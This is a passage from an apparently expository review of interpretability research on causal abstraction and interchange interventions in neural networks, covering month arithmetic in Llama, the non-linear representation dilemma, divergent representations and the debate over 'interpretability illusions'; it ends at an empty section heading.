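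In a second experiment, which is harder to interpret, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language people speak in a city, separately from facts such as its country or time zone. On new pairs of cities, swaps changed the language correctly only 14.3% of the time. After sorting, accuracy was about 98% both among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. They conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general.

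The 98% doesn't show that the subspace represents English or Spanish at all, because sorting would produce the same kind of groups even if the edit had no effect. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city into another should leave the answer as "English". An edit with no effect would therefore pass every test within a language and fail whenever the languages differed.

### Months: a circle or a sum?

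In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models represent the months in order around a circle. The model could therefore move six steps around the circle from August and arrive directly at February. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

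The researchers first compared three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. They searched for each variable in every layer at the last token of the prompt. Just before the feedforward part of layer 18, swaps of the starting month were 93% accurate and swaps of the number to add were 98% accurate. Just after it, swaps of the resulting month were 85% accurate. Questions about weekdays, hours and ordinary addition gave a similar pattern at the same layer.

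These results show where the model combines the two inputs, but not how. Both accounts include the starting month, the number to add and the result. They differ over whether the model also computes the full sum, 14 in the example, before wrapping around.

Swaps between questions about months can't show whether the model computes this sum. "Six months after August" has a sum of 8 + 6 = 14 and "one month after January" has a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, but both give February. If an analyst swaps the result of either into a third question about months, the model should answer "February" either way, so a variable for the sum and a variable for the resulting month would get the same score.

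Feucht and colleagues solved this by swapping activations from questions about months into addition prompts ("a + b ="), where 2 and 14 are different answers. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave either the sum before it wraps around at 12, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15, which both correspond to March, produced different numbers. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, as it did for twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

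Swaps in the other direction worked too. Activations from "6 + 8 =" led the model to answer "February" to a question about months. Such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answered comparable questions correctly without a swap.

The model's mistakes also fit the addition account. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when it had to wrap around past December. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so a model that moved around a circle shouldn't show such a difference.

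An analyst who chose "position on the circle of months" as the variable could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model uses this circle for the addition. The circle is present in the activations for the starting month, and it appears again at the last token in layers 22 to 25. But the researchers could not reliably find it at that token in layer 18, where the model combines the inputs.

### How the model represents the sum

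The model uses circles for the sum, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. A position on a circle of period T gives the remainder after division by T. For 14, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. The numbers 4 and 24 have the same remainders, so larger periods help to distinguish them from 14.

Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feedforward part of layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

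To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers learned the relevant directions from addition prompts and used them to change the sum in questions about months. For example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 for "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their usual radius. It mostly failed for some questions, including "three months after January". Later parts of the network may also rely on other information.

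The case for weekdays is weaker because it is unclear which number the model assigns to each day. Swaps into addition prompts gave sums that were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. The researchers therefore used that numbering to score swaps in the other direction, but their steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Switching off the addition neurons also harms the model's answers about weekdays, but "set the weekday sum to 6" has no settled meaning until someone understands the numbering.

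### Thousands of explanations for one network

For a small enough network, researchers can try every explanation of a given kind. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

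They searched for explanations in two ways. One was to look for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR without the rest of the network, and they found 85 perfect ones. They then counted the ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other way was to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a perfect score for one did not rule out the other.

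Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts overstate the number of different accounts of the network's reasoning, because two explanations can share an algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves little evidence for ruling out explanations. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. More demanding tasks may therefore leave fewer valid explanations. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from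 ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't settle the matter either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit their tests, rather than an arbitrary one. It also points out that if at least one explanation fits perfectly, dropping some of the tests can't reduce the number of explanations that fit.

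Comparing whole networks may provide evidence that swaps do not. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm and measured how easily a linear function could convert one network's activations into another's.

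On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Researchers could use the same approach on the logic task by building networks that use the and-first and or-first formulas and checking which ones GPT-2 Small resembles. They would not have to find each intermediate variable, but they would still need a list of candidate algorithms.

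### Declaring only the answers

The accuracy score uses only an algorithm's final output, so Muratore and Mathis designed Programmable Semantic Interventions to replace the algorithm with two declarations. The first specifies which answers correspond to the variable's possible values, and the second specifies how a swap should change the answer.

In 47 + 28, the ones digits add up to 15, so we carry a 1 and the answer is 75. Without the carry, it would be 65. The analyst specifies these two answers and the rule that the base problem, 47 + 28, should take on the source problem's carry. If the source is 12 + 34, which has no carry, the model should answer 65 after the swap. The analyst does not specify how the model adds the digits or in what order.

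The method then measures how the unedited model divides its probability among the declared answers on the source prompt. It searches for a subspace that, when swapped, makes the model divide its probability the same way among the base prompt's declared answers. It pairs prompts at random, whereas standard distributed alignment search uses a prepared list of pairs with the correct answer for each.

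Leaving out the algorithm lowers performance very little. In one test, the task was to find the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. With the same amount of training, Programmable Semantic Interventions scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on the version, compared with 91.7% for distributed alignment search. Programmable Semantic Interventions scored lower than distributed alignment search in published tests on facts about cities, where the model's probabilities were often spread over many answers.

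The method also works when nobody can write down an algorithm, as with school science questions. Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace on Gemma 2 2B's own answers to such questions and swapped it between them. The model then chose the same option as on the source question 94.8% of the time. When its answer to the source question was wrong, the swap reproduced that answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. The model's own answers are therefore a better target than the correct ones for studying what the model does.

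These results limit what we can infer about a model's reasoning from a high score. If two algorithms predict the same answers after a swap, they get the same score, even if their other steps differ. In the logic task, both formulas predict that swapping the final answer will make the base's answer match the source's, so a perfect score on that test would support them equally. The score helps distinguish the formulas only if the analyst also swaps an intermediate variable on which they disagree.

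Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that more than one subspace may pass the test. The declarations can also contain much of the solution. To list 75 and 65 as the possible answers, the analyst has to know how to add and how a carry changes the sum.

### How the score depends on the test pairs

An interchange test is informative only if the swap should sometimes change the answer. Muratore and Mathis give an extreme example in which GPT-2 Small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One variable is the identity of the repeated name. In this benchmark, changing that variable doesn't change which name the model should choose, so leaving the network alone scores 100%, while replacing all the activations at the relevant site scores 95.7%. The benchmark therefore compares the scores the model gives to the two names instead of only checking which name it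 chooses.

A milder version of the problem affects the multiple-choice test. Its score is the average over three types of pair. One version of Programmable Semantic Interventions had the following results:

| What differs between base and source | Should the answer change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | Yes | 100% |
| Labels of the options | No | 91.4% |
| Both | Yes | 79.3% |
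| Average | | 90.2% |

Making no swap scores 33% because it is correct for the pairs that differ only in their labels. The swaps average 90.2%, but a fifth of the swaps on the hardest pairs fail. For facts about cities, half the pairs test a fact that the swap should not change, and swapping a *random* subspace already scores between 50% and 62%.

The score also depends on how researchers read the model's answer. In the test of the carry, one subspace scored 46.3% when the model could give any number, but 71.3% when researchers compared only the probabilities of the two declared answers. The swap often moved the model toward the correct sum of the two, but the model often wrote a number that was neither.

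Even with the same network and the same simplified model, the number of units an intervention changes can affect how often the two agree. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a version that had half as many units in one hidden layer. Each test swapped the values of a random selection of the remaining 256 units between two images. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped (about 26 units per test), but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50% (about 128 units).

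Neither figure is the simplified model's general accuracy. Asiaee recommends stating how the inputs and swaps were chosen and reporting results for both mild and strong interventions. Asiaee also provides confidence intervals that stay valid if researchers check results as they go and stop when they have enough evidence. With these intervals, 93 tests were enough to establish that agreement under the mild swaps was at least 90%. More tests would make that estimate more precise but would not show whether the simplified model has the right variables.

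## Untrained networks that can be matched to any algorithm

Several algorithms can fit one trained network equally well, as in the XOR experiments. The problem becomes much worse if the analyst may use any alignment map. Most researchers use linear maps, which pick out directions in the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some limit on the map, almost any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it. They also trained flexible maps under which networks with random weights passed the usual tests. The interventions on these networks behaved consistently, so an analyst could easily mistake the results for evidence of how the network works.

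### A table that passes every swap

Suppose a network receives a whole number n from 1 to 4 and has two activations. The first equals n and the second is always 0. The network answers "high" if the first is above 2.5 and "low" otherwise, so it answers "high" for 3 and 4 and "low" for 1 and 2. It does not use whether n is odd or even.

An absurd algorithm for the same task works out whether n is odd or even, stores the result in a variable R, and later checks R against n. It gives the right answer if R is correct and the opposite answer if R is wrong. R is always correct on ordinary inputs, so the algorithm and the network agree on them. Interventions ought to reveal the difference, because setting R to the wrong value reverses the algorithm's answer, and the network has no R.

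We can match them anyway by relabeling the network's activation states. We give the state for input n the new coordinates (n, n), so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. The first coordinate represents R, which we read by checking whether that coordinate is odd or even. To swap R, we copy the source's first coordinate into the base. With base 1 and source 4, this gives the coordinates (4, 1), which no input produces, so we can choose which activations they stand for. We choose the activations (4, 41), because a first activation of 4 makes the network answer "high", as the algorithm does when R is wrong for input 1. The second activation, 41, only keeps this pair different from the others.

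| Source (base is 1) | R after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activations in our table | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | low | (1, 0) | low |
| 2 | even | high | (4, 21) | high |
| 3 | odd | low | (1, 31) | low |
| 4 | even | high | (4, 41) | high |

If we fill in the entries for the other bases in the same way, all sixteen swaps pass. R also has a determinate effect, since on base 1 both even sources lead to "high" and both odd ones to "low". But the rule connecting R to the answer is entirely in our table, which we filled in from the algorithm's outputs. A similar table would work for whether n is prime.

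### The theorem

The proof by Sutter and colleagues extends this idea to networks with many layers and infinitely many possible inputs. A reversible alignment map φ converts the activations h of each layer into an equally long list of new coordinates. To intervene on a variable, the analyst computes φ(h), replaces the coordinates that stand for the variable, and converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. The linear version of φ is essentially a rotation, but the theorem allows any reversible function.

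For every algorithm that solves the task, the theorem guarantees a φ under which every interchange intervention leads to the output the algorithm predicts. It rests on five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation state from which the rest of the network produces it.
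- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions requires the network to resemble the algorithm in any other way. Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if we treat activations as exact real numbers. The third can fail in principle for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

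The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs on a list. φ can therefore map the activation states these inputs produce so that no two share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the analyst can determine any of the algorithm's variables from it.

After a swap, the coordinates come from different inputs, and their combination usually matches no state the network reaches without intervention. The coordinates still contain everything needed to compute the algorithm's answer, partly because the spare coordinate records the base. The map φ⁻¹ can therefore send the combination to an activation state from which the network gives that answer. A small enough change to the activations doesn't change the answer, so each answer has a whole region of states and there are always enough of them. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

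Building the map this way requires knowing the later layers completely and the algorithm's answer in every case. Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data.

### Networks with random weights

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could produce such maps, using reversible neural networks as flexible maps and comparing them with linear ones. In their main task, the input is four short vectors. The correct answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units learned this task with more than 99% accuracy.

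One candidate algorithm makes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether they agree. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network has combined the comparisons by then. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map.

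The researchers then tried the same algorithm on untrained networks with random weights. The most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next name should be Juana. The algorithm's variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. A flexible map matched the algorithm to randomly initialized models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. It also matched the algorithm to the trained versions of the two smallest models, though less accurately than before training.

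The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, so it is surprising that they can pass the intervention test. Because φ is reversible, converting the activations and then converting them back changes nothing unless the analyst makes a swap, so an untrained model still fails to identify the right name. When the analyst makes a swap, φ⁻¹ can produce activations that lead to the right name. The model therefore gives correct answers only when someone intervenes, which suggests that the map is solving the task. Consistent with this explanation, the map's error for the smallest untrained model levelled off between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly, much as it can when a network learns a task.

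Simpler maps became sufficient as the language model learned. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

In practice, a flexible map can match a network only to algorithms that the map has the capacity to fit. On the vector task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the entire first vector and does all the comparisons in the last step, and accuracy stayed near 50%. With only 1,000 training examples, the map could fit more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on its training examples. The trained network kept different inputs distinct, but it placed inputs with the same results for the two comparisons very close together,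 which probably made it hard for the map to separate them.

### Requiring linear maps

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which does block the odd–even algorithm in the small network. A linear swap there sets the first activation to

b + c(s − b)

where b and s are the base and source numbers and c is between 0 and 1. For base 1, this number never falls as the source goes from 1 to 4, so the answers can change from "low" to "high" at most once. The algorithm requires low, high, low, high.

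Sutter and colleagues also tested linear maps on networks that they had trained to use a known algorithm. The task was to combine three comparisons, a, b and c. The first algorithm computes "(a and b) or (b and c)", and the second computes "b and (a or c)", which always gives the same answer. In the layer where the network trained to use the first algorithm stored its intermediate results, linear maps were almost perfectly accurate for that algorithm and about 75% accurate for the second. For a network trained to use the second algorithm, they were about 65% accurate for the first. Flexible maps made both algorithms fit both networks almost perfectly.

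This is good evidence that linear maps can identify the right algorithm if the network stores its variables linearly. But the researchers trained these networks to keep each variable in a fixed group of neurons, so they stored variables linearly by design. For an ordinary network, linear storage needs separate evidence.

Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's position in the length of a vector instead of its direction. But they note that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear form in a pretrained large language model, so linear maps are a reasonable starting point for such models. If a linear search fails, the model may lack the variable or may store it in some other way.

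According to *Parasite Features* (2026), linear maps can also find variables that aren't there, by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable the analyst is looking for. With linear maps more general than rotations, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible maps. The paper therefore still recommends trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check whether the pathways they find are spurious.

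### Simplicity, new inputs and random baselines

Another option is to prefer simple maps, whether or not they are linear. The table in the small network needs an entry for every pair of inputs, so it has 16 entries for four inputs and a million for a thousand. Describing a direction in the activations takes the same few numbers for any number of inputs.

It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. If a linear map scores 90% and a small nonlinear one scores 99%, we can't tell from the scores which is closer to what the network does. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a concept that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from that debate, including controls for how much a probe can memorize and penalties for the length of its description, but none settled it.

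Testing on new inputs revealed a difference between the trained and untrained models when the names were new as well as the sentences. The main language-model experiments used new sentences for testing, but many of the names had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, the flexible map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map was reasonably accurate.

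However, testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal that the map is doing most of the computation. On the vector task, the flexible map still scored above 80% on new random vectors with an untrained network. The maps that fitted both "and–or" algorithms also succeeded on new vectors. A map can learn a general rule, such as how to tell whether two vectors match, and apply it to new cases while the network contributes very little.

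It therefore helps to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights and compare the scores. In the main indirect-object experiment, the eight-layer map scored about 100% before and after the model's training, so its score on the trained model was no evidence that the model had learned the algorithm. Linear maps' scores followed the model's own performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to infer from this that the model stores the variable linearly, but say they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

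A random baseline also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network. It measures how well the map can match an algorithm to an untrained network, so the wrong algorithm could still score well above it.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behavior

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if the two match under any reversible map. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, far too many physical systems would count as running a given program. Some philosophers hoped to avoid this problem by requiring the causes inside the system to match the steps of the program. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if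 the choice of map is unrestricted.

Geiger and colleagues defend their broad definition by arguing that even a strange map provides control. With such a map, we know how to set each variable and what will follow, and we can change one variable without changing the others.

In their example, a circuit has to decide whether two pairs of inputs are alike in the sense used in the vector task, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part records whether the second pair matches, but it does exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. We can therefore describe the circuit as if it made both comparisons and then combined them. To change the first comparison without affecting the second, we have to set D₁ to the new value and also replace the rule that determines D₂. This description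 predicts the result of every such intervention, yet many people would deny that the circuit makes the second comparison.

Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation. People usually want to explain the behavior they have observed and also to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Most tasks also extend beyond any fixed list of examples.

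Suppose a child can do the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child does it by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, the child's internal state represented at most the sameness of faces. An explanation can support such predictions only if the system's own processing assigns new inputs to the right variables. Geiger and colleagues expect this when the variables correspond to "vehicles native to how the system works". Our odd–even table doesn't meet this requirement because it has no entry for the number 5.

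Some evidence suggests that more natural variables help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a price-comparison question that used a different currency.

Distinguishing implementation from explanation is useful, but "implements" then means very little. If every large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, we learn nothing from naming one of those algorithms except that the network solves the task. Interpretability researchers usually want to claim that the algorithm explains the network, so they need evidence that the algorithm predicts something new.

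### Which measures detect a wrong explanation?

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests more than thirty measures of causal abstraction on ten systems whose correct high-level explanation is known. The systems include a gas of simulated particles, a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 processor simulated down to its transistors, and a transformer compiled from a known program. The researchers paired each correct explanation with deliberately wrong ones and checked whether each measure distinguished them.

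Only some intervention-based measures reliably distinguished correct explanations from wrong ones. An explanation could reproduce a system's outputs, or name variables that a probe could read accurately, and still be wrong. The researchers also constructed six faults that are hard to detect from ordinary observations. Interchange intervention accuracy, which checks only the final output, detected two of them.

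The paper proposes a measure called causal abstraction error. To compute it, an analyst intervenes on several variables at once, compares the results with the explanation's predictions, and also disturbs the parts of the system that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right. The measure detected all six faults, but missed two without the last step. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors take more. If an explanation fails in 1% of tests, an analyst needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

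Only two of the benchmark systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, had any supposedly irrelevant parts, so most of the evidence in favor of disturbing such parts comes from the constructed faults.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers wrote the maps by hand. They acknowledge that their measure evaluates a given map, and that someone could still make one complicated enough to pass. If a tester accepted the coordinates in our odd–even table as the small network's variables, the table would have no error. The benchmark therefore shows how to detect a wrong explanation when the map is sensible, but not how to tell whether it is.

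### What a determinate effect establishes

Whether an intervention has a determinate effect depends on both the network and the map. Anyone with the small network and our table can set R to "even" and know what answer will follow, which is all that control requires. This doesn't show that the network uses R when nobody intervenes, or where R is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that exact agreement between two models under interventions doesn't locate the high-level variables in the detailed one.

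To learn about the network's own computation, an analyst needs predictions that the map could not have been fitted to produce. Predictions about the new names in the indirect-object task are one example. Feucht and colleagues also found that activations from questions about months produce sums, not months, when swapped into addition prompts. A map that had learned only which month to produce would not easily explain that result, but a swap can also succeed through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

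## Interventions that create states the network does not normally reach

The two-neuron network that computes "p and q" has only four inputs, so without intervention its activations are always one of (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) or (0.60, 1.28). The successful swap along A produced (0.60, 1.28), one of these four states. The failed swap of the first neuron produced (0.60, 0.94), which the network never reaches without intervention.

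An edit can therefore give a concept its intended value while putting the activations in a combination that no input produces. Whether the concept has a determinate effect may depend on whether we count such combinations as allowed realizations. In the two-neuron network, the wrong answer was a sign of the problem. The problem is harder to notice when the edited network still gives the predicted answer, because it may have reached that answer in a way it never normally would.

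### Why swaps leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a disk to show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disk of radius r around the origin. Take a source at (r, 0) and a base at (0, r), both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), whose distance from the center is

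√(r² + r²) = r√2

The edited state is about 41% farther out than any natural state in the class, although each of its coordinates has an ordinary value.

Grant and colleagues also prove that if coordinate swaps never leave a set of states, the set must contain every combination of its coordinates' values. Swaps can build any such combination by starting with one state in the set and copying in the other values one at a time from states that have them. Each swap stays in the set, so the finished combination belongs to it too. The only convex sets (those without dents or holes) that meet this condition are boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. The same reasoning applies to swaps along learned directions, with those directions as the axes. These swaps are sure to produce natural states only if the concepts that the directions represent vary independently in the data.

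Grant and colleagues then measured the shift for three common methods:

- mean-difference patching, which adds a steering vector made from average activations;
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them;
- Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions to swap.

The first two tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third used a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers matched each edited state with the natural state it should have reproduced. They then measured the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is how far the points in one set have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the distance was greater than the baseline for natural states. In the autoencoder test, the researchers changed no features, so encoding and decoding alone shifted the activations. Grant and colleagues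 stress that these measurements don't show that earlier conclusions based on the methods are wrong.

### Harmless departures

Many claims are unaffected by a departure from natural states if the departure does not change what later layers compute. Any change in the null space of the next weight matrix meets this condition, however unusual the resulting activations are.

Later layers can be insensitive to a departure from normal states for other reasons too. Suppose coordinate A is ±1 when coordinate B is low and ±3 when B is high, and the network uses only A's sign. Setting A to +1 when B is high creates a pair that no input produces, but the output is the same as when A is +3.

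The same departure can still matter for a different claim. If an added vector v has no effect only because two contributions cancel, it still changes both contributions and could mislead an analyst studying the individual weights. Another analyst might add v on purpose, to check that later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues therefore don't think anyone can list the harmless departures without first specifying the claim.

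### Harmful departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it undermines the claim that the analyst wants to make. One way this can happen is that the edit activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. In their example, four activations feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). An analyst adds this difference to the B states to turn them into A.

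| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits give the predicted answer, so the method has a perfect score. But the first edit works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

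An unnatural state can also leave behavior unchanged in the contexts the analyst tested but change it in others. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context value c from elsewhere in the network. The score for A is unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3. The score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 + c − 1. The network outputs the answer with the highest score, with ties between A and B going to A.

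For the first edited state, A scores 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5, so the answer changes to C once c exceeds 0.75. For the natural states, this threshold is at least 1.25. An analyst who tested the edit only at c = 0 would not see that the edited state gives C at c = 1, where no natural state does.

### The dispute over dormant directions

Researchers had already argued about a case of this kind. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

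Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, so the output after a successful swap should be 5.

| What the analyst swaps | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the source and base differ by 4 in the first unit, and the swap splits this difference equally between the first two units. The dormant unit rises to 2 and adds 4 to the output. The swap controls the output perfectly, but the third unit, which normally does the copying, doesn't change.

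Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task, where the model has to name the person who didn't give the gift. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the order of the names, first in the feedforward activations of layer 8 and then in the residual stream just after it. Earlier work had found that this feedforward layer contributes little to the task.

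The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward layer, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, which cannot affect the layer's output. Swapping the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. They concluded that the direction was an "interpretability illusion". In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the disconnected part, so they accepted that direction as one the model uses.

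They expected such illusions to be common. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in this feedforward layer have no effect on its output, so the layer has many disconnected directions. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

They also found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, where a swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. This helped explain why a well-known method for editing facts works even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store them. The edit can activate a dormant pathway instead of changing a stored fact.

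Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that a direction the network really uses can also have a disconnected part. The third unit in the copying network is an example. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that both sides consider correct.

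This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues believe that rescaling it to length one, as the original code does, would make the problem worse, but rescaling would change the output to 5. The misleading direction would also give 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is closer to the target than 1.8. The objection therefore holds, because the test can't identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling.

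Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of the original questions right. A percentage reduction in preference can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. They also objected that each direction in the experiment on facts was trained on a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work for others.

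Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated the point about accuracy. Several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, and three parts that each reduced the preference for that answer by half its original size would together reverse it. Both groups found the order of the names in the residual stream at layer 8, so they mainly disagreed about how to describe the feedforward direction. Wu and colleagues regard it as a fact about the geometry of activations rather than an illusion.

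The −8% figure for the whole layer is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the test that Wu and colleagues criticized. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel and the swap could change only one of them. They considered this unlikely, partly because a suitable direction existed even with random weights.

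### What later work adds

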